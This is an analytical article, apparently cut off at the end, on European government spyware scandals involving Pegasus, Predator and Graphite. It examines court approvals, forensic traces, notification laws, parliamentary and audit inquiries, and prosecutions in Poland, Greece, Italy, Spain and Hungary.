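The exception for urgent cases creates a similar opening. Polish agencies may carry out surveillance for up to five days without a judge's approval, but the prosecutor must ask the court for approval within that time. If the court refuses, the agency must destroy the material. Between 2018 and 2024 the police got approval for 10,704 urgent requests, but nobody publishes how often an agency started surveillance and the prosecutor never went to court. A phone tap would capture only five days of calls in that time, but Czerniak notes that a single login with spyware can be enough to copy everything on the phone. The agency may therefore have finished before a judge has seen the request.

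If the Greek government is right that the state did not use Predator, the spyware never came before the country's approval system. The intelligence service's wiretap on the journalist Thanasis Koukakis ended in August 2020, and Predator infected his phone in 2021. In Spain, even if all 18 people watched with the Supreme Court's approval were among the 65 targeted Catalans, there would be no known order for the other 47. The state may have approvals it has not disclosed, or another spyware customer may have carried out the infections. Even a conscientious Supreme Court judge could not have prevented an operation by a foreign government or one that nobody brought to the court.

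A less direct example comes from Hungary, where police raided two IT specialists linked to Magyar's party, Tisza, in July 2025. The domestic intelligence agency is not allowed to conduct raids. According to documents obtained by the investigative outlet Direkt36 and described by IntelliNews, it pressed the police to act quickly on an anonymous tip about child abuse material, and staff of another intelligence service took part in the searches and extracted the data from the seized devices. The agency declined to comment. If the documents are accurate, the intelligence services got the data through a police investigation, without having to hack the devices.

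### Do high approval rates show careful requests?

Polish judges hardly ever refuse surveillance requests. An agency might argue that this is because its requests are sound, since officers know what a judge will accept and prosecutors weed out the weak cases first. The official police figures that Czerniak collected allow a partial test of this explanation.

| Year | Police requests | Prosecutors refused | Judges refused | Approved requests that produced evidence |
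|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8,451 | 205 | 8 | 1,790 (22%) |
| 2019 | 8,196 | 116 | 15 | 1,303 (16%) |
| 2020 | 10,155 | 150 | 21 | 1,471 (15%) |
| 2021 | 11,074 | 155 | 7 | 1,672 (15%) |
| 2022 | 9,781 | 156 | 13 | 1,308 (14%) |
| 2023 | 9,341 | 135 | 11 | 861 (9%) |
| 2024 | 8,868 | 170 | 110 | 1,165 (14%) |

Judges received about 56,000 requests from 2018 to 2023 and refused 75, or roughly one in 750. Prosecutors had already turned down 917, about twelve times as many. This partly supports the agencies' reply, because screening by prosecutors leaves fewer bad requests for the judge. Approvals for a shorter period than the agency wanted also do not count as refusals. But prosecutors had the full files and judges did not, so judges may have refused so few requests partly because they saw less.

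The figures for 2024 are harder for the agencies to explain. Judges refused ten times as many requests as the year before, although the police sent slightly fewer and the procedure had not changed. The judges probably became stricter, in a year when prosecutors opened an investigation into Pegasus and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland. The police may instead have suddenly started writing much worse requests, but that is less likely. If judges had refused requests at the 2024 rate from 2018 to 2023, they would have rejected about 700 instead of 75. One year of data does not establish a trend, and even in 2024 judges approved almost 99 percent of the requests that reached them.

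Most approved requests produced nothing that prosecutors could use in a criminal case. Czerniak suggests that either the surveillance was unnecessary or the agency had obtained the material improperly. But the last column of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because surveillance can also clear a suspect, and the totals count each extension as a new request, which lowers the percentage.

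These figures also leave out the agencies that used Pegasus. They were the CBA, the Internal Security Agency and military counterintelligence, according to figures that Adam Bodnar, a later Prosecutor General, gave parliament and TVP Info reported. Use of Pegasus peaked at 162 people in 2021, when judges refused only seven police requests. The Prosecutor General's yearly report covers every service, but its 2020 total of 35 court refusals does not match the figures for the individual services, which sum to 29. Either number is about half a percent of the requests.

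These reports also don't show which requests involved Pegasus. Since April 2025, a Polish transparency group has been asking the authorities whom they used it against and on what scale. It has received five court judgments, nearly all different, and in November 2026 it brought part of the dispute to the European Court of Human Rights (Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, *Kogo inwigilowano Pegasusem?*, 2026).

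An independent body could get better evidence by drawing 1,000 approved requests at random and giving each, with the agency's complete file, to judges who do not know how the first judge decided. If the requests were careful, the new judges should reject only a handful. A hundred rejections would mean that the original approvals resulted more from the procedure than from the quality of the requests. Inspectors could also submit invented requests with an obvious flaw, such as no evidence against the target, and count how many the judges approve.

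Reversing the present legal rule, as Czerniak suggests, would also provide a test. Judges would then have to write reasons for approving surveillance but not for refusing it. If refusals rose sharply while the requests stayed the same, some earlier approvals must have come from judges avoiding the paperwork.

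## How did the targets find out?

In the best-known European cases, targets learned of the surveillance from researchers, technology companies, journalists or the European Parliament rather than from their own governments. Italy's parliamentary committee confirmed the surveillance of the rescue activists Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia only in June 2025, four months after WhatsApp warned both men. Spain's government did announce infections on its own initiative, but these were infections of its own ministers' phones.

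### Traces on the phone

Spyware has to send what it copies to a server, and the phone's logs may record the connection. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* reports on the logs from the device of a European journalist who asked to remain anonymous. They showed a series of requests to one server in January and early February 2025, when the server matched a technical pattern that Citizen Lab had already linked to Graphite. The logs also contained an iMessage account that was active at about the same time, and Citizen Lab concluded that the attacker had used it for a zero-click attack.

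Citizen Lab found evidence of Pegasus in a sequence of events on the iPhone of Stelios Kouloglou, a member of the European Parliament's spyware inquiry. At 10:16 on 21 October 2022, the phone looked up an email address through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. Two minutes later, a Pegasus process used mobile data. Citizen Lab found more Pegasus activity on 6 and 7 March 2023, while the committee was arguing over its final report.

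Examiners can often tell which product was on a phone and on what dates. Finding nothing proves much less, because phones overwrite their logs and, according to Citizen Lab, Paragon tries to delete the traces of an infection.

Examiners who cannot name the customer can sometimes still narrow down who it is. Vendors normally give each customer its own servers and accounts, so an account found on two phones points to a single customer. The email address on Kouloglou's phone had also appeared in attacks on Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in Europe, and Citizen Lab believes the same Pegasus customer was responsible. Kouloglou's phone was in Greece during the first infection and in Belgium during the second. This suggests that the customer's license covered several EU countries, which shortens the list of suspects. Citizen Lab found no sign that the Greek government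 was involved, although Kouloglou had helped plan the committee's visit to Greece and was about to take part in it.

To identify the "one customer", investigators usually need records from the vendor or an admission by an agency. *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Paragon had not answered the requests that Italian magistrates had sent to Israel. The Italian committee's report named the customer in the cases of Casarini and Caccia, which nothing on their phones could have done.

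Examiners also depend on someone bringing them the phone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU lawmaker who investigated spyware abuse was hacked with Pegasus* that Kouloglou contacted Citizen Lab in May 2026, three and a half years after his phone was first infected, and only because a lawyer had sent him there.

### Warnings from companies

Phone owners who suspect nothing are unlikely to ask for an examination. Companies such as WhatsApp and Apple can detect attacks that pass through their own services and warn those owners. Seven of the roughly 90 accounts that WhatsApp warned in January 2025 were in Italy.

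Ciro Pellegrino of Fanpage told the Reuters Institute that he received an email from Apple on 29 April 2025. It was in English, and he thought it might be a scam. But the sender was genuine, the email contained no links, and the same text reached him through iMessage and his Apple account. His editor, Francesco Cancellato, had already received WhatsApp's warning. Pellegrino contacted Citizen Lab.

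Apple sent Kouloglou three warnings, on 2 March 2023, 29 August 2023 and 10 April 2024, but he does not remember any of them. The first came four days before his phone was infected a second time. The phone was still running iOS 15.5, and versions of iOS 16 fixed the flaws the attackers used, so an update that week might have kept them out. Citizen Lab wants companies that send these alerts to study how past recipients reacted and to redesign the warnings.

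Apple sends its warnings in batches, often months or more after an attack. The companies' warnings also contain little detail. WhatsApp named Paragon's spyware, but Apple told Pellegrino only that advanced spyware had targeted him, and Meta told Mattia Ferrari, the chaplain of Casarini's group, that the attacker was "sophisticated". None of these warnings identified the government involved.

Police forces have a reasonable complaint about this system, because a company that detects an attack cannot tell whether a judge approved it. A drug trafficker under lawful surveillance may therefore get the same warning as a journalist. The companies also decide whom to warn. Philip Di Salvo, a surveillance researcher at St. Gallen, told the Reuters Institute that big technology companies had so far sided with individual security, but that this could change under Donald Trump.

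### Leaked lists

The Pegasus Project began with a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that may have been targets of Pegasus, according to the European Parliament's *Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration in the application of Union law* (2023). A number's presence on such a list does not prove that anyone attacked the phone, let alone got into it. But investigators can use the list to find owners and ask to examine their phones, as analysts did in Hungary.

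A list can also show the pattern of targets, which a single phone cannot. In November 2022, Greek media published the names of 33 more people in the Greek scandal, all prominent in politics, business or the media. The European Parliament's committee used this kind of evidence to argue against the theory that a private actor had run Predator, calling it "highly implausible, as it would not explain the choice of targets". But the argument depends on how reliable the list is, and outsiders can rarely check whether a leaker left names out.

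### The disagreement over Pellegrino's phone

In Italy, two teams examined some of the same phones and appeared to reach opposite conclusions about Pellegrino. Citizen Lab reported in June 2025 that he had been attacked with Graphite. Prosecutors then had a panel of university professors examine the phones of seven people, including his, according to Cronache della Campania's *Paragon case* (2026). The professors found traces consistent with spyware on only three phones, all Android devices, according to Particle.news' *Forensic Report Finds Three Phones Hit in Single Night*.

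| Phone | Warning from | Citizen Lab, by June 2025 | Prosecutors' experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casarini (Android) | WhatsApp | Infected on seven dates between 22 December 2024 and 31 January 2025 | Traces of an attack on 14 December 2024 |
| Caccia (Android) | WhatsApp | Infected on 23 December 2024 | Traces of an attack on 14 December 2024 |
| Cancellato (Android) | WhatsApp | No trace found | Traces of an attack on 14 December 2024 |
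| Pellegrino (iPhone) | Apple | Targeted, infection not confirmed | No trace found |

Much of the contradiction comes from loose use of the word "infected". Citizen Lab calls a person "targeted" if a customer selected them for infection, and "infected" only if evidence on the phone shows that the attempt succeeded. It described the anonymous journalist, whose device had contacted a Graphite server, as infected. On Pellegrino's iPhone it found the iMessage account used to attack that journalist, but it reported no contact with a server. Some headlines dropped the distinction, including Particle.news' *Citizen Lab Finds Paragon Graphite Spyware Infected Two Journalists*. Both teams are right if the attack on Pellegrino failed.

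Citizen Lab and the experts could also both be right if the attack on Pellegrino succeeded. The experts' evidence on the three Android phones included irregularities in WhatsApp's database, but the attack on Pellegrino came through iMessage, which would leave traces elsewhere. The experts may have looked for those traces too, but they examined his phone later than Citizen Lab did, and some of the logs may have disappeared by then.

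The other rows of the table show why either team's failure to find traces doesn't prove that a phone wasn't hacked. The experts found traces on Cancellato's phone after Citizen Lab had found none, a result Citizen Lab welcomed in *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). The two teams' dates for the activity on Caccia's phone differ by nine days, probably because they were reading different traces.

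The evidence that Pellegrino was a target is strong, since Apple warned him before Citizen Lab had looked at his phone. It is still unclear whether the attacker got into the phone. The experts could help clarify this by stating whether they searched for the iMessage account and whether the logs from early 2025 were still there.

### When does the state have to tell?

Targets would not need to find out in these ways in a country with a working notification law. Greece had such a law until March 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Deems Surveillance Powers Unconstitutional* (2024). People could ask the communications privacy authority, ADAE, about past surveillance of them, and ADAE could answer if that did not endanger an investigation.

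The journalist Thanasis Koukakis complained to ADAE in August 2020 to find out whether his phone was being tapped. The intelligence service ended its tap on him the same day, according to *Greece* (2026), a statement by the International Press Institute, a press freedom group. Seven months later, before he had learned of the tap, parliament passed a government amendment that barred ADAE from telling anyone about national-security surveillance, even after it had ended and disclosure would do no harm. The timing suggests that the government wanted to hide his case, but nobody has proved this. The ban also applied to other people under national-security surveillance. iGuRu's *ADAE 2019-2021* (2022) reports that prosecutors issued 15,475 national-security orders in 2021, up from 11,680 in 2019.

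The ban also stopped Nikos Androulakis, the opposition leader, from getting the order against him and the material collected, which he requested from ADAE in 2022. He challenged the refusal before the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, which ruled in his favour on 5 April 2024. The court held that a total ban, even where disclosure would not endanger national security, excessively restricted the confidentiality of communications and breached the Greek constitution, EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights, according to *Greece / Council of State / Case No. 465/2024*, a summary from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The government replied that it had already changed the law, as To Vima's *Surveillance Law's Unconstitutionality Revives Debate Over Phone Tapping Scandal* reports. A December 2022 law had replaced the ban, but the ruling does not cover it. Human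 Rights Watch considers the new law more permissive than the ban, though still flawed.

Both men won their cases, but neither has received an explanation. Androulakis says the authorities still have not carried out the 2024 ruling. ADAE told Koukakis it could not answer him because the intelligence service refused to hand over his file. In March 2026 the Council of State ordered the service to send the file to the court within three months. If the service had destroyed the file, it had to state which law allowed this and then reconstruct the file, according to To Vima's *Greece's Top Court Orders Intelligence Agency to Open Spy Files*.

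The service had changed its answers over time, according to the legal commentary *Το ΣτΕ απέναντι στο απόρρητο της ΕΥΠ* (Stamatiadis, 2026). It first said it might have destroyed the file, then assured ADAE that the prosecutor's orders were properly on record but secret, and finally told the court it could not find its own requests to the prosecutor. The judges held that these contradictions, together with the refusal to show ADAE the file, violated Koukakis's rights, including his right to effective protection by a court. The full court listed his case again for 11 December 2026, and his lawyer said the service's latest answers would reveal serious failings, according to the Greek news site Dnews (2026).

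The other countries offer targets even less. Authorities in Spain and Hungary have cited national security when victims asked for basic information, Rijtano reports. Poland has no general duty to notify. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked member states to notify people who had been under surveillance. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member who served on the inquiry, told Rijtano three years later that "nothing has been done".

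### The case against telling people

Agencies have serious reasons to resist notifying targets. Suppose the police read a man's messages for three months because they suspect him of moving money for a smuggling ring, find nothing, and close his file. If they tell him, he may mention it to a cousin who works for the ring. The cousin will change his phone, and the police will lose a case that took them a year to build. If the notice mentions spyware, the ring might also learn that its encrypted app doesn't protect its messages.

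The usual answer, as in the German system, is to delay the notice and let an independent body decide for how long. In this example, the body could postpone the notice while the police are still watching the cousin and review the file every year. The Court of Justice of the EU applies much the same standard as the Strasbourg court when authorities obtain data held by telephone companies.

In a separate opinion in the Androulakis case, Dimitrios Kyrillopoulos, a vice-president of the Council of State, proposed separating notice that the state had intercepted a person's communications from an explanation of why. The authorities would decide in each case how much to disclose. This partly answers the objection about methods, since the authorities can tell someone that the police read their messages from March to June without naming the tool.

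Cost is a weaker objection. At half an hour each, reviewing Greece's 15,475 orders from 2021 would take about 7,700 hours, or four to five full-time jobs.

A harder problem is that delay can become permanent. An agency can say every year that the danger continues, and a reviewer who depends on its documents is as poorly placed to disagree as the Polish judges were. Koukakis's case shows a more basic obstacle, since no reviewer can release a file that the agency says it cannot find. The Council of State's method partly addresses these problems, but only for targets who already know enough to sue. Its judges read the secret papers in closed session, and if they find the secrecy unjustified, they adjourn so that the target can see the papers and respond.

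Androulakis found out because the European Parliament alerted him that a trace of Predator spyware had been detected on his phone. ADAE then checked his telephone company and found that the intelligence service had tapped his line from September to December 2021. The records of a tap stay with the company and the agency, where the target cannot see them. If the service had only tapped his line and nobody had tried to use Predator on him, there would have been no trace on his phone, and Greek law at the time would have prevented ADAE from telling him about the tap.

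## Could anyone check afterwards how the spyware had been used?

The Greek privacy authority ADAE could confirm the tap on Nikos Androulakis because his telephone company, not the intelligence service, kept the record of it. In Thanasis Koukakis's case, ADAE needed the intelligence service's own file, which the service withheld.

Spyware leaves no record at a telephone company, so anyone who wants to know how an agency used it needs the agency's records or the vendor's. An inquiry's findings therefore depend on which records its members have a right to see, and on who wrote and kept them.

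### The money trail

Poland's state auditors found the purchase of Pegasus within months, though they were not looking for spyware. In early 2018 the Supreme Audit Office (NIK) was reviewing the previous year's spending on justice. One of its auditors later told the Senate committee they had concluded that money from the justice ministry's Justice Fund could not lawfully go to the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA), because the law allows the CBA to draw only on the state budget.

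NIK's *How the Minister of Justice allocated funds to assist victims* explains that the fund exists mainly to give crime victims legal, psychological or financial help, and that money awarded against convicted people pays for it. In 2017 the fund had more than 600 million zloty and spent about 90 million, according to Radio Kraków's *NIK*. The CBA received 25 million, more than a quarter of the year's spending.

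The documents give a fairly complete history of the deal. TVP World's *Woś accused of violating public finance discipline in Pegasus case* reports that NIK's former president, Krzysztof Kwiatkowski, testified and presented a letter of 18 September 2017 from the head of the CBA to the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, stamped by the minister's office. Eleven days later the ministry and the CBA signed a classified agreement. Both confirmed the payment in January 2018 and settled the account in February.

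NIK also holds two invoices for the 25 million, described in TVN24's *Poland's state auditor reveals invoices for purchase of special technology*. Neither mentions Pegasus. The ministry's paperwork calls the purchase "special technology for detecting and preventing crime", and a TVN24 reporter linked it to Pegasus by its price. naTemat reports that the parliamentary commission that later investigated the affair also traced most of the 25 million, but not all of it, to the fund.

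The audit worked because a payment passes through several offices, and each keeps a record of it. The CBA could classify its agreement with the ministry, but the ministry still had to enter 25 million zloty in its accounts. The auditors could not learn from these records whose phones the CBA meant to infect.

Kwiatkowski announced that NIK would report the deputy minister who supervised the fund for breaching public finance rules, but the CBA still kept the software and used it on Krzysztof Brejza the year after the audit.

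### Two Polish parliamentary inquiries

The Senat looked into Pegasus while the Law and Justice party (PiS) still governed. Its committee could invite witnesses but could not compel them, so it depended on people who were willing to talk, such as the auditors, and the officials who had ordered the surveillance could stay away.

The lower house, the Sejm, set up a commission of inquiry in January 2024, after PiS had lost power. The commission could summon witnesses, including Ziobro, and covered the period from November 2015 to November 2023. It adopted its 700-page report on 21 October 2026, and was the first Polish commission of inquiry to divide its report into three parts by level of secrecy. Everyone can read the public part, members of the Sejm could learn of the secret part at a closed sitting, and the top-secret part went to a few selected recipients.

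The closed sitting took place on 1 December. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of PiS, had announced that the great majority of his party's members would stay away, Rzeczpospolita reports. PiS then asked for the record of the debate to be made public. The Speaker, Włodzimierz Czarzasty, saw no reason to release it, according to WP Wiadomości's *Co z odtajnieniem obrad ws. Pegasusa?* (2026).

According to Notes from Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026), PiS maintains that the agencies used Pegasus only with court approval and against people they had good reason to suspect. The secret part of the report may contain evidence that refutes this, or its evidence may be weak. Polish voters cannot tell which, and PiS's opponents decide whether it stays secret.

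Prosecutors have stronger powers than either inquiry, since they can seize records and bring charges. By December 2026 they had questioned 236 witnesses, according to Monroy, and 44 people had the formal status of victims, less than 8 percent of the 578 people the agencies targeted. The investigations are still under way, so these figures do not show that the other 534 were legitimate targets.

Seized files can also show what happened to the material after the agency collected it. Waldemar Żurek, the present justice minister, says that Bogdan Święczkowski, the national prosecutor under PiS, requested Pegasus surveillance of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and former PiS ally who had become a critic. He says Święczkowski demanded the recordings and then received weekly reports on Giertych's private conversations, including matters covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. *Polish prime minister Donald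 Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) quotes the accusation, which Żurek made on social media. If the accusation is true, a list of infected phones would have revealed only a small part of the abuse. But no court has yet tested it, and Żurek is both justice minister and Prosecutor General, as Ziobro was when Poland bought Pegasus.

### Who controlled the Polish system?

In Poland, a system must pass an official security check, called accreditation, before it handles classified information. The Sejm commission found that Pegasus had no accreditation and that nobody had applied for it. This finding is easier to test than most of the commission's conclusions, because the former officials now facing accusations would have a strong reason to produce a certificate if one existed.

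The commission's chair, Magdalena Sroka, told the Sejm that several of the agencies had at first refused to use Pegasus because they considered it unsafe.

Anyone examining the system for accreditation in 2017 would have had to ask where the data went and who held the passwords. Experts from the Internal Security Agency (ABW) answered those questions nine years later for the National Prosecutor's Office (Prokuratura Krajowa), which published a summary in *Opinie biegłych ABW dotyczące bezpieczeństwa i funkcjonowania systemu Pegasus*. Smalley quotes the main findings.

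The server that infected the phones "remained under the manufacturer's exclusive control". The CBA operated the rest of the system but lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts, so it could not fully verify how the system sent and stored data. The data left Poland through an anonymising network, a chain of servers abroad that hides where traffic comes from and where it is going. NSO Group also installed updates and gave technical support remotely. During this work, surveillance continued and the company had full access to the system and could change its software and settings.

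The prosecutors concluded that NSO had "technical access" to what the CBA collected, but said they could not establish whether the company had obtained material from any particular operation. Some accounts go further, including reports that NSO took opposition leaders' data and sent it to Israel. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said on 2 December that NSO had "full access" (Smalley, 2026, *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware*). That is a fair summary if he meant that the company could have read the data, but he has not published evidence that it did. Żurek confirmed in the Sejm that NSO had the technical means, but did not say whether it had used them.

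If the experts are right, NSO could have seen what was collected in Poland, contrary to its claim that nobody at the company can see what its clients collect. NSO may still not have looked at the data.

The ABW is not a neutral source, since it used Pegasus itself and now works under Tusk's government. But two other sources, with very different motives from the ABW's and from each other's, support its central finding. An NSO executive testified to much the same in WhatsApp's lawsuit. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running the servers that deliver the spyware and relay the data, and monitoring its customers' systems.

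The vendor's control also weakens the records as evidence. If a watchdog had asked the CBA in 2019 whether anyone else could read Brejza's messages, an honest officer would have had to say he did not know. The CBA also could not have guaranteed that the system's log of who had been infected was complete or unaltered, because NSO could change the software while it was running. There is no evidence that NSO altered any record.

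### The log check that Italy declined

In Italy, Paragon, the vendor of Graphite, proposed a check. Copasir's members inspected the two agencies that used the spyware and questioned Paragon behind closed doors on 9 April 2025. In June, Copasir cleared the intelligence services of targeting Francesco Cancellato.

Paragon then told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had offered the Italian government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against the journalist in breach of Italian law and the contract. The company said it had ended its contracts in Italy because the authorities chose not to proceed.

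The intelligence services did not deny the offer. Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy’s intel committee to declassify spyware hearing* quotes sources in Rome who called the proposed inspection of Graphite's logs "invasive, unverifiable in terms of scope, results and methodology". They said that giving a foreign company access to the agencies' platforms would have exposed secret data and damaged Italy's reputation among allied services. They also disputed that Paragon had ended the contract unilaterally. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* reports their account that both sides agreed to suspend Graphite on 14 February and signed a document ending the relationship on 12 April.

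Copasir took Paragon's statement as an attack on its work. It voted unanimously to reserve the right to declassify the transcript of the April hearing.

The agencies' objection deserves some weight. Graphite's logs presumably contain the phone numbers of people under investigation for terrorism or espionage, and Paragon's engineers should not read them. Paragon also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because a finding that the Italians had broken the contract would have supported its claim to be the ethical company in the trade. Italy would have had no independent way to check Paragon's interpretation of the logs.

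These objections apply to Paragon reading the logs, but not to Copasir or to experts appointed by a magistrate. A search for one phone number, carried out on the agency's premises, shows whether that number is in the logs and reveals nothing about the other targets. Paragon's engineers could have explained the format of the logs without seeing the contents.

Paragon's statement also proves less than it seems to. An intelligence service would probably have refused to let an outsider read the logs even if it had nothing to hide on this subject.

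When prosecutors confirmed the hack of Cancellato's phone in March 2026, John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said it raised "serious questions about why no confirmation was surfaced" in the earlier official inquiries. This may be partly because Copasir inspected two possible customers, while the prosecutors' experts examined the phone. Both could be right if a third customer, either another Italian body or a foreign government, attacked Cancellato. The agencies may also have kept incomplete records or misled Copasir.

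Only Paragon can easily tell these explanations apart, because it probably has records of which customer sent the attack. According to Decode39, Paragon's senior officials were willing in June 2025 to cooperate with magistrates if they received an official request. A year later, the company had still not answered the magistrates.

### When the papers are in order

Spain's two official checks, by parliament's secrets committee and the ombudsman, began with the CNI intelligence service's own list of the 18 Catalans it had approval to watch. The ombudsman examined the approvals and found that the CNI had acted lawfully in those cases.

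An inspector who starts with the approvals will find only operations that somebody approved. Citizen Lab started with the phones, but it could not read the CNI's files. Most of the 65 people it counted therefore cannot learn from the ombudsman's finding who attacked them. To learn more, someone would have to compare every number that the CNI entered into its spyware with the list of approvals, and seek an explanation for any number missing from that list.

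Hungary's data-protection authority also investigated the Pegasus cases and reported in January 2022 that it had found nothing unlawful. But it was applying a law that the European Court of Human Rights had already faulted in *Szabó and Vissy*, and under that law, surveillance may be lawful with little more than a minister's approval.

Approvals without written reasons cause a similar problem. An inspector who obtains a complete file in Greece or Poland may find only a request and a signature, with nothing to show whether anyone considered the request before signing it.

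### What has opened in Hungary

Péter Magyar's government, elected in April 2026, has full access to its predecessor's records. By June it had dismissed every director-general who had led an intelligence agency under Viktor Orbán (Panyi 2026, *Magyar Purges Orbán-Era Spy Chiefs, Names Russia Hybrid Warfare Expert*). It gave strategic oversight of all the agencies to Péter Buda, a former counterintelligence officer who had criticised Orbán's use of them against domestic opponents. Buda says he will stay only as long as the job is free of party politics, but his team sits in the Prime Minister's Office and he reports to Péter Tóth, Magyar's former campaign manager.

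The public still cannot read the internal review that Magyar presented on 4 December. According to him, the services watched even people who signed up for demonstrations held by his party, Tisza. Euronews' *A Tisza kezdeményezi a nemzetbiztonsági bizottság összehívását* (2026) reports that Tisza has asked for parliament's national security committee to meet and review the work of the authorities that protect the constitution.

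A month earlier, Hungary had put tens of thousands of communist-era police files in an online database, including a good deal of information about surveillance before 1990. The review of surveillance under Orbán is not yet public.

Magyar's review has the opposite bias to the agencies' earlier denials. The new chiefs have no reason to hide what Orbán's people did, and Magyar, who describes himself as a victim, has some reason to exaggerate it. Exaggerating would be much harder if the committee's opposition members could see the same documents as Tisza's members. The people on the alleged lists could also say whether the entries about them are accurate.

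In Poland, too, official records were opened only after voters had removed the government that did the spying. Brejza's phone was infected during a campaign that PiS won, and a commission with the power to summon witnesses began work more than four years later. Elections are therefore a poor substitute for inspections, particularly when the surveillance may help the government win.

### Which records and powers made a check possible

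| Inquiry | What it could examine | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE, Greece | Telephone company records | The state tapped Androulakis | Who used Predator; why the service tapped Koukakis |
| NIK, Poland | Ministry accounts and invoices | 25 million zloty went unlawfully to the CBA | Who the targets were |
| Sejm commission, Poland | Summoned witnesses and classified material | Nobody sought accreditation | Whether its secret evidence would persuade an outsider |
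| Prosecutors and ABW experts, Poland | The workings of the Pegasus system | NSO controlled the infection server and could reach the data | Whether NSO took any |
| Copasir, Italy | The two agencies with Graphite | The agencies watched three activists | Who hacked Cancellato |
| Prosecutors, Italy | The targets' phones | Somebody hacked Cancellato | Which customer did it |
| Ombudsman, Spain | Approvals for 18 people | Those operations were lawful | Who attacked the other Catalans |

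The firmest findings came from records that the agency could not edit, such as the telephone company's data, the ministry's accounts and the traces on the phones. Inquiries that could summon witnesses also learned a lot, especially about who had made the decisions. But no inquiry in the table has publicly matched a full list of infected phones against a full list of approvals, which would be the most direct test of whether an agency stayed within the law.

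An audit log could make that test routine if neither the agency nor the vendor could alter it. An officer would have to enter the court approval number before the spyware would start. The system would then record the time, the officer, the target's phone number and the approval, and immediately send a copy to the court. Each entry could also include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if anyone later changed or removed an entry, the codes would no longer match.

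Such a log would have exposed the three current and former CBA officers who allegedly copied a lawyer's messages before seeking a judge's approval. The system would have refused to start without an approval number. If the officers had made one up, the court would have received an entry that day with no match in its files.

The vendor's control of the infection server is a security problem for the customer, but it could help inspectors check the official figures. The server must hold a count of the phones it has infected. If the vendor had counted 170 infected phones in Poland in 2021, against the 162 people in the official figures, someone would have had to explain the other eight. The vendor would need to hand over only the total, which would reveal nothing about the targets. Inspectors would still have to trust a foreign company's count, and Paragon's silence towards the Italian magistrates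 suggests that vendors will provide one only if the contract or the law requires it.

Even a perfect log can't show whether the stated reason for surveillance was true. A court had approved the surveillance of Brejza, so his log entry would have looked normal. An inspector would have to compare the case file with what the judge received to discover that the request rested on manipulated facts, as the Sejm commission says it did.

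Reading every file would take a long time, but a random sample would often be enough to find misuse. Suppose that 20 of the 578 Polish cases were political. An inspector who drew 60 files at random would have about an 89 percent chance of picking at least one of them. She would still need a complete file to recognise the case as political, and enough independence to report it while the government that ordered the surveillance was still in office.

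## Who has been held to account in court?

The only known criminal convictions in the five European scandals are of four business people in Athens. Polish prosecutors have charged former officials, Spanish judges have closed and reopened investigations, and WhatsApp has won a lawsuit against NSO Group in California. How far each case got depended largely on who held the evidence, whether a court could make them hand it over, and whether the government that ran the surveillance was still in office.

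### The executives in Athens

All four defendants came from the business side of Predator. Tal Dilian founded Intellexa, which sold the spyware, and his former wife, Sara Hamou, held a managerial role. To Vima describes Felix Bitzios as Intellexa's beneficial owner and links Giannis Lavranos to Krikel, the firm that bought the spyware. On 26 February 2026, after 39 hearings, Judge Nikos Askianakis found them guilty of illegally accessing information systems, interfering with personal data and violating the secrecy of communications. He held that they had acted together and with third parties, who were not on trial.

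Each defendant received a sentence of 126 years and eight months. The sentences are so long partly because the court counted the attacks as separate offences instead of one continuing offence. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* explains that nobody can serve more than eight years, because all the offences were misdemeanours, and that the court suspended the sentences until the appeal. The appeal is due to begin on 11 December 2026 before a three-member court, according to the Greek news site Parapolitika.

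The prosecution began with 116 alleged targets, but the court counted 87 victims because in 20 instances the attackers had sent only test messages, and some targets appeared more than once. It also dropped the charges that require a victim's complaint for 108 people who had not made one. Some of them may not have known enough to complain, but others did. Manolis Velergakis, a lawyer for the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis, noted that several serving ministers targeted with Predator never complained or submitted their phones for examination. They may have wanted to protect the government, or they may not have wanted examiners going through their phones.

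John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told ICIJ that no executive of a mercenary spyware company had previously been convicted and sentenced to prison. Dilian calls the verdict unfounded and says he will not be a scapegoat. The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026) reports his claim that his technology went only to governments, which were responsible for how they used it. If that is true, some government was the customer in Greece, and it has never been tried, although the court convicted its suppliers.

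### Why no Greek official has stood trial

Two officials lost their posts over the scandal in August 2022: Panagiotis Kontoleon, the director of the National Intelligence Service, and Grigoris Dimitriadis, the prime minister's nephew and secretary-general, who oversaw the service. Neither has faced charges over Predator. Dimitriadis sued the journalist Thanasis Koukakis for defamation, but an Athens court dismissed the case and ordered Dimitriadis to pay €7,000 in costs, according to in.gr's *Predator Spyware Scandal* (2026).

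In July 2024, after a two-year inquiry, Supreme Court prosecutor Georgia Adeilini announced that no government agency or official had been involved with Predator. ABC News' *Probe clears Greek government agencies in spyware scandal* reports that the opposition called this a cover-up. She did find enough evidence to prosecute company owners and representatives for misdemeanours, according to OCCRP's *Greek Supreme Court Chief Prosecutor Exonerates Intel Service of Spyware Attack*, and that led to the Athens trial.

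Her decision also archived the part of the case concerning the state. Under Greek law, a prosecutor can reopen an archived case only if new facts emerge. Since then, the argument has been more about whether any of the evidence is new than about whether it points to the state. Prosecutors have so far rejected every attempt to reopen it.

| Decision | What others put forward | Prosecutor's answer |
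|---|---|---|
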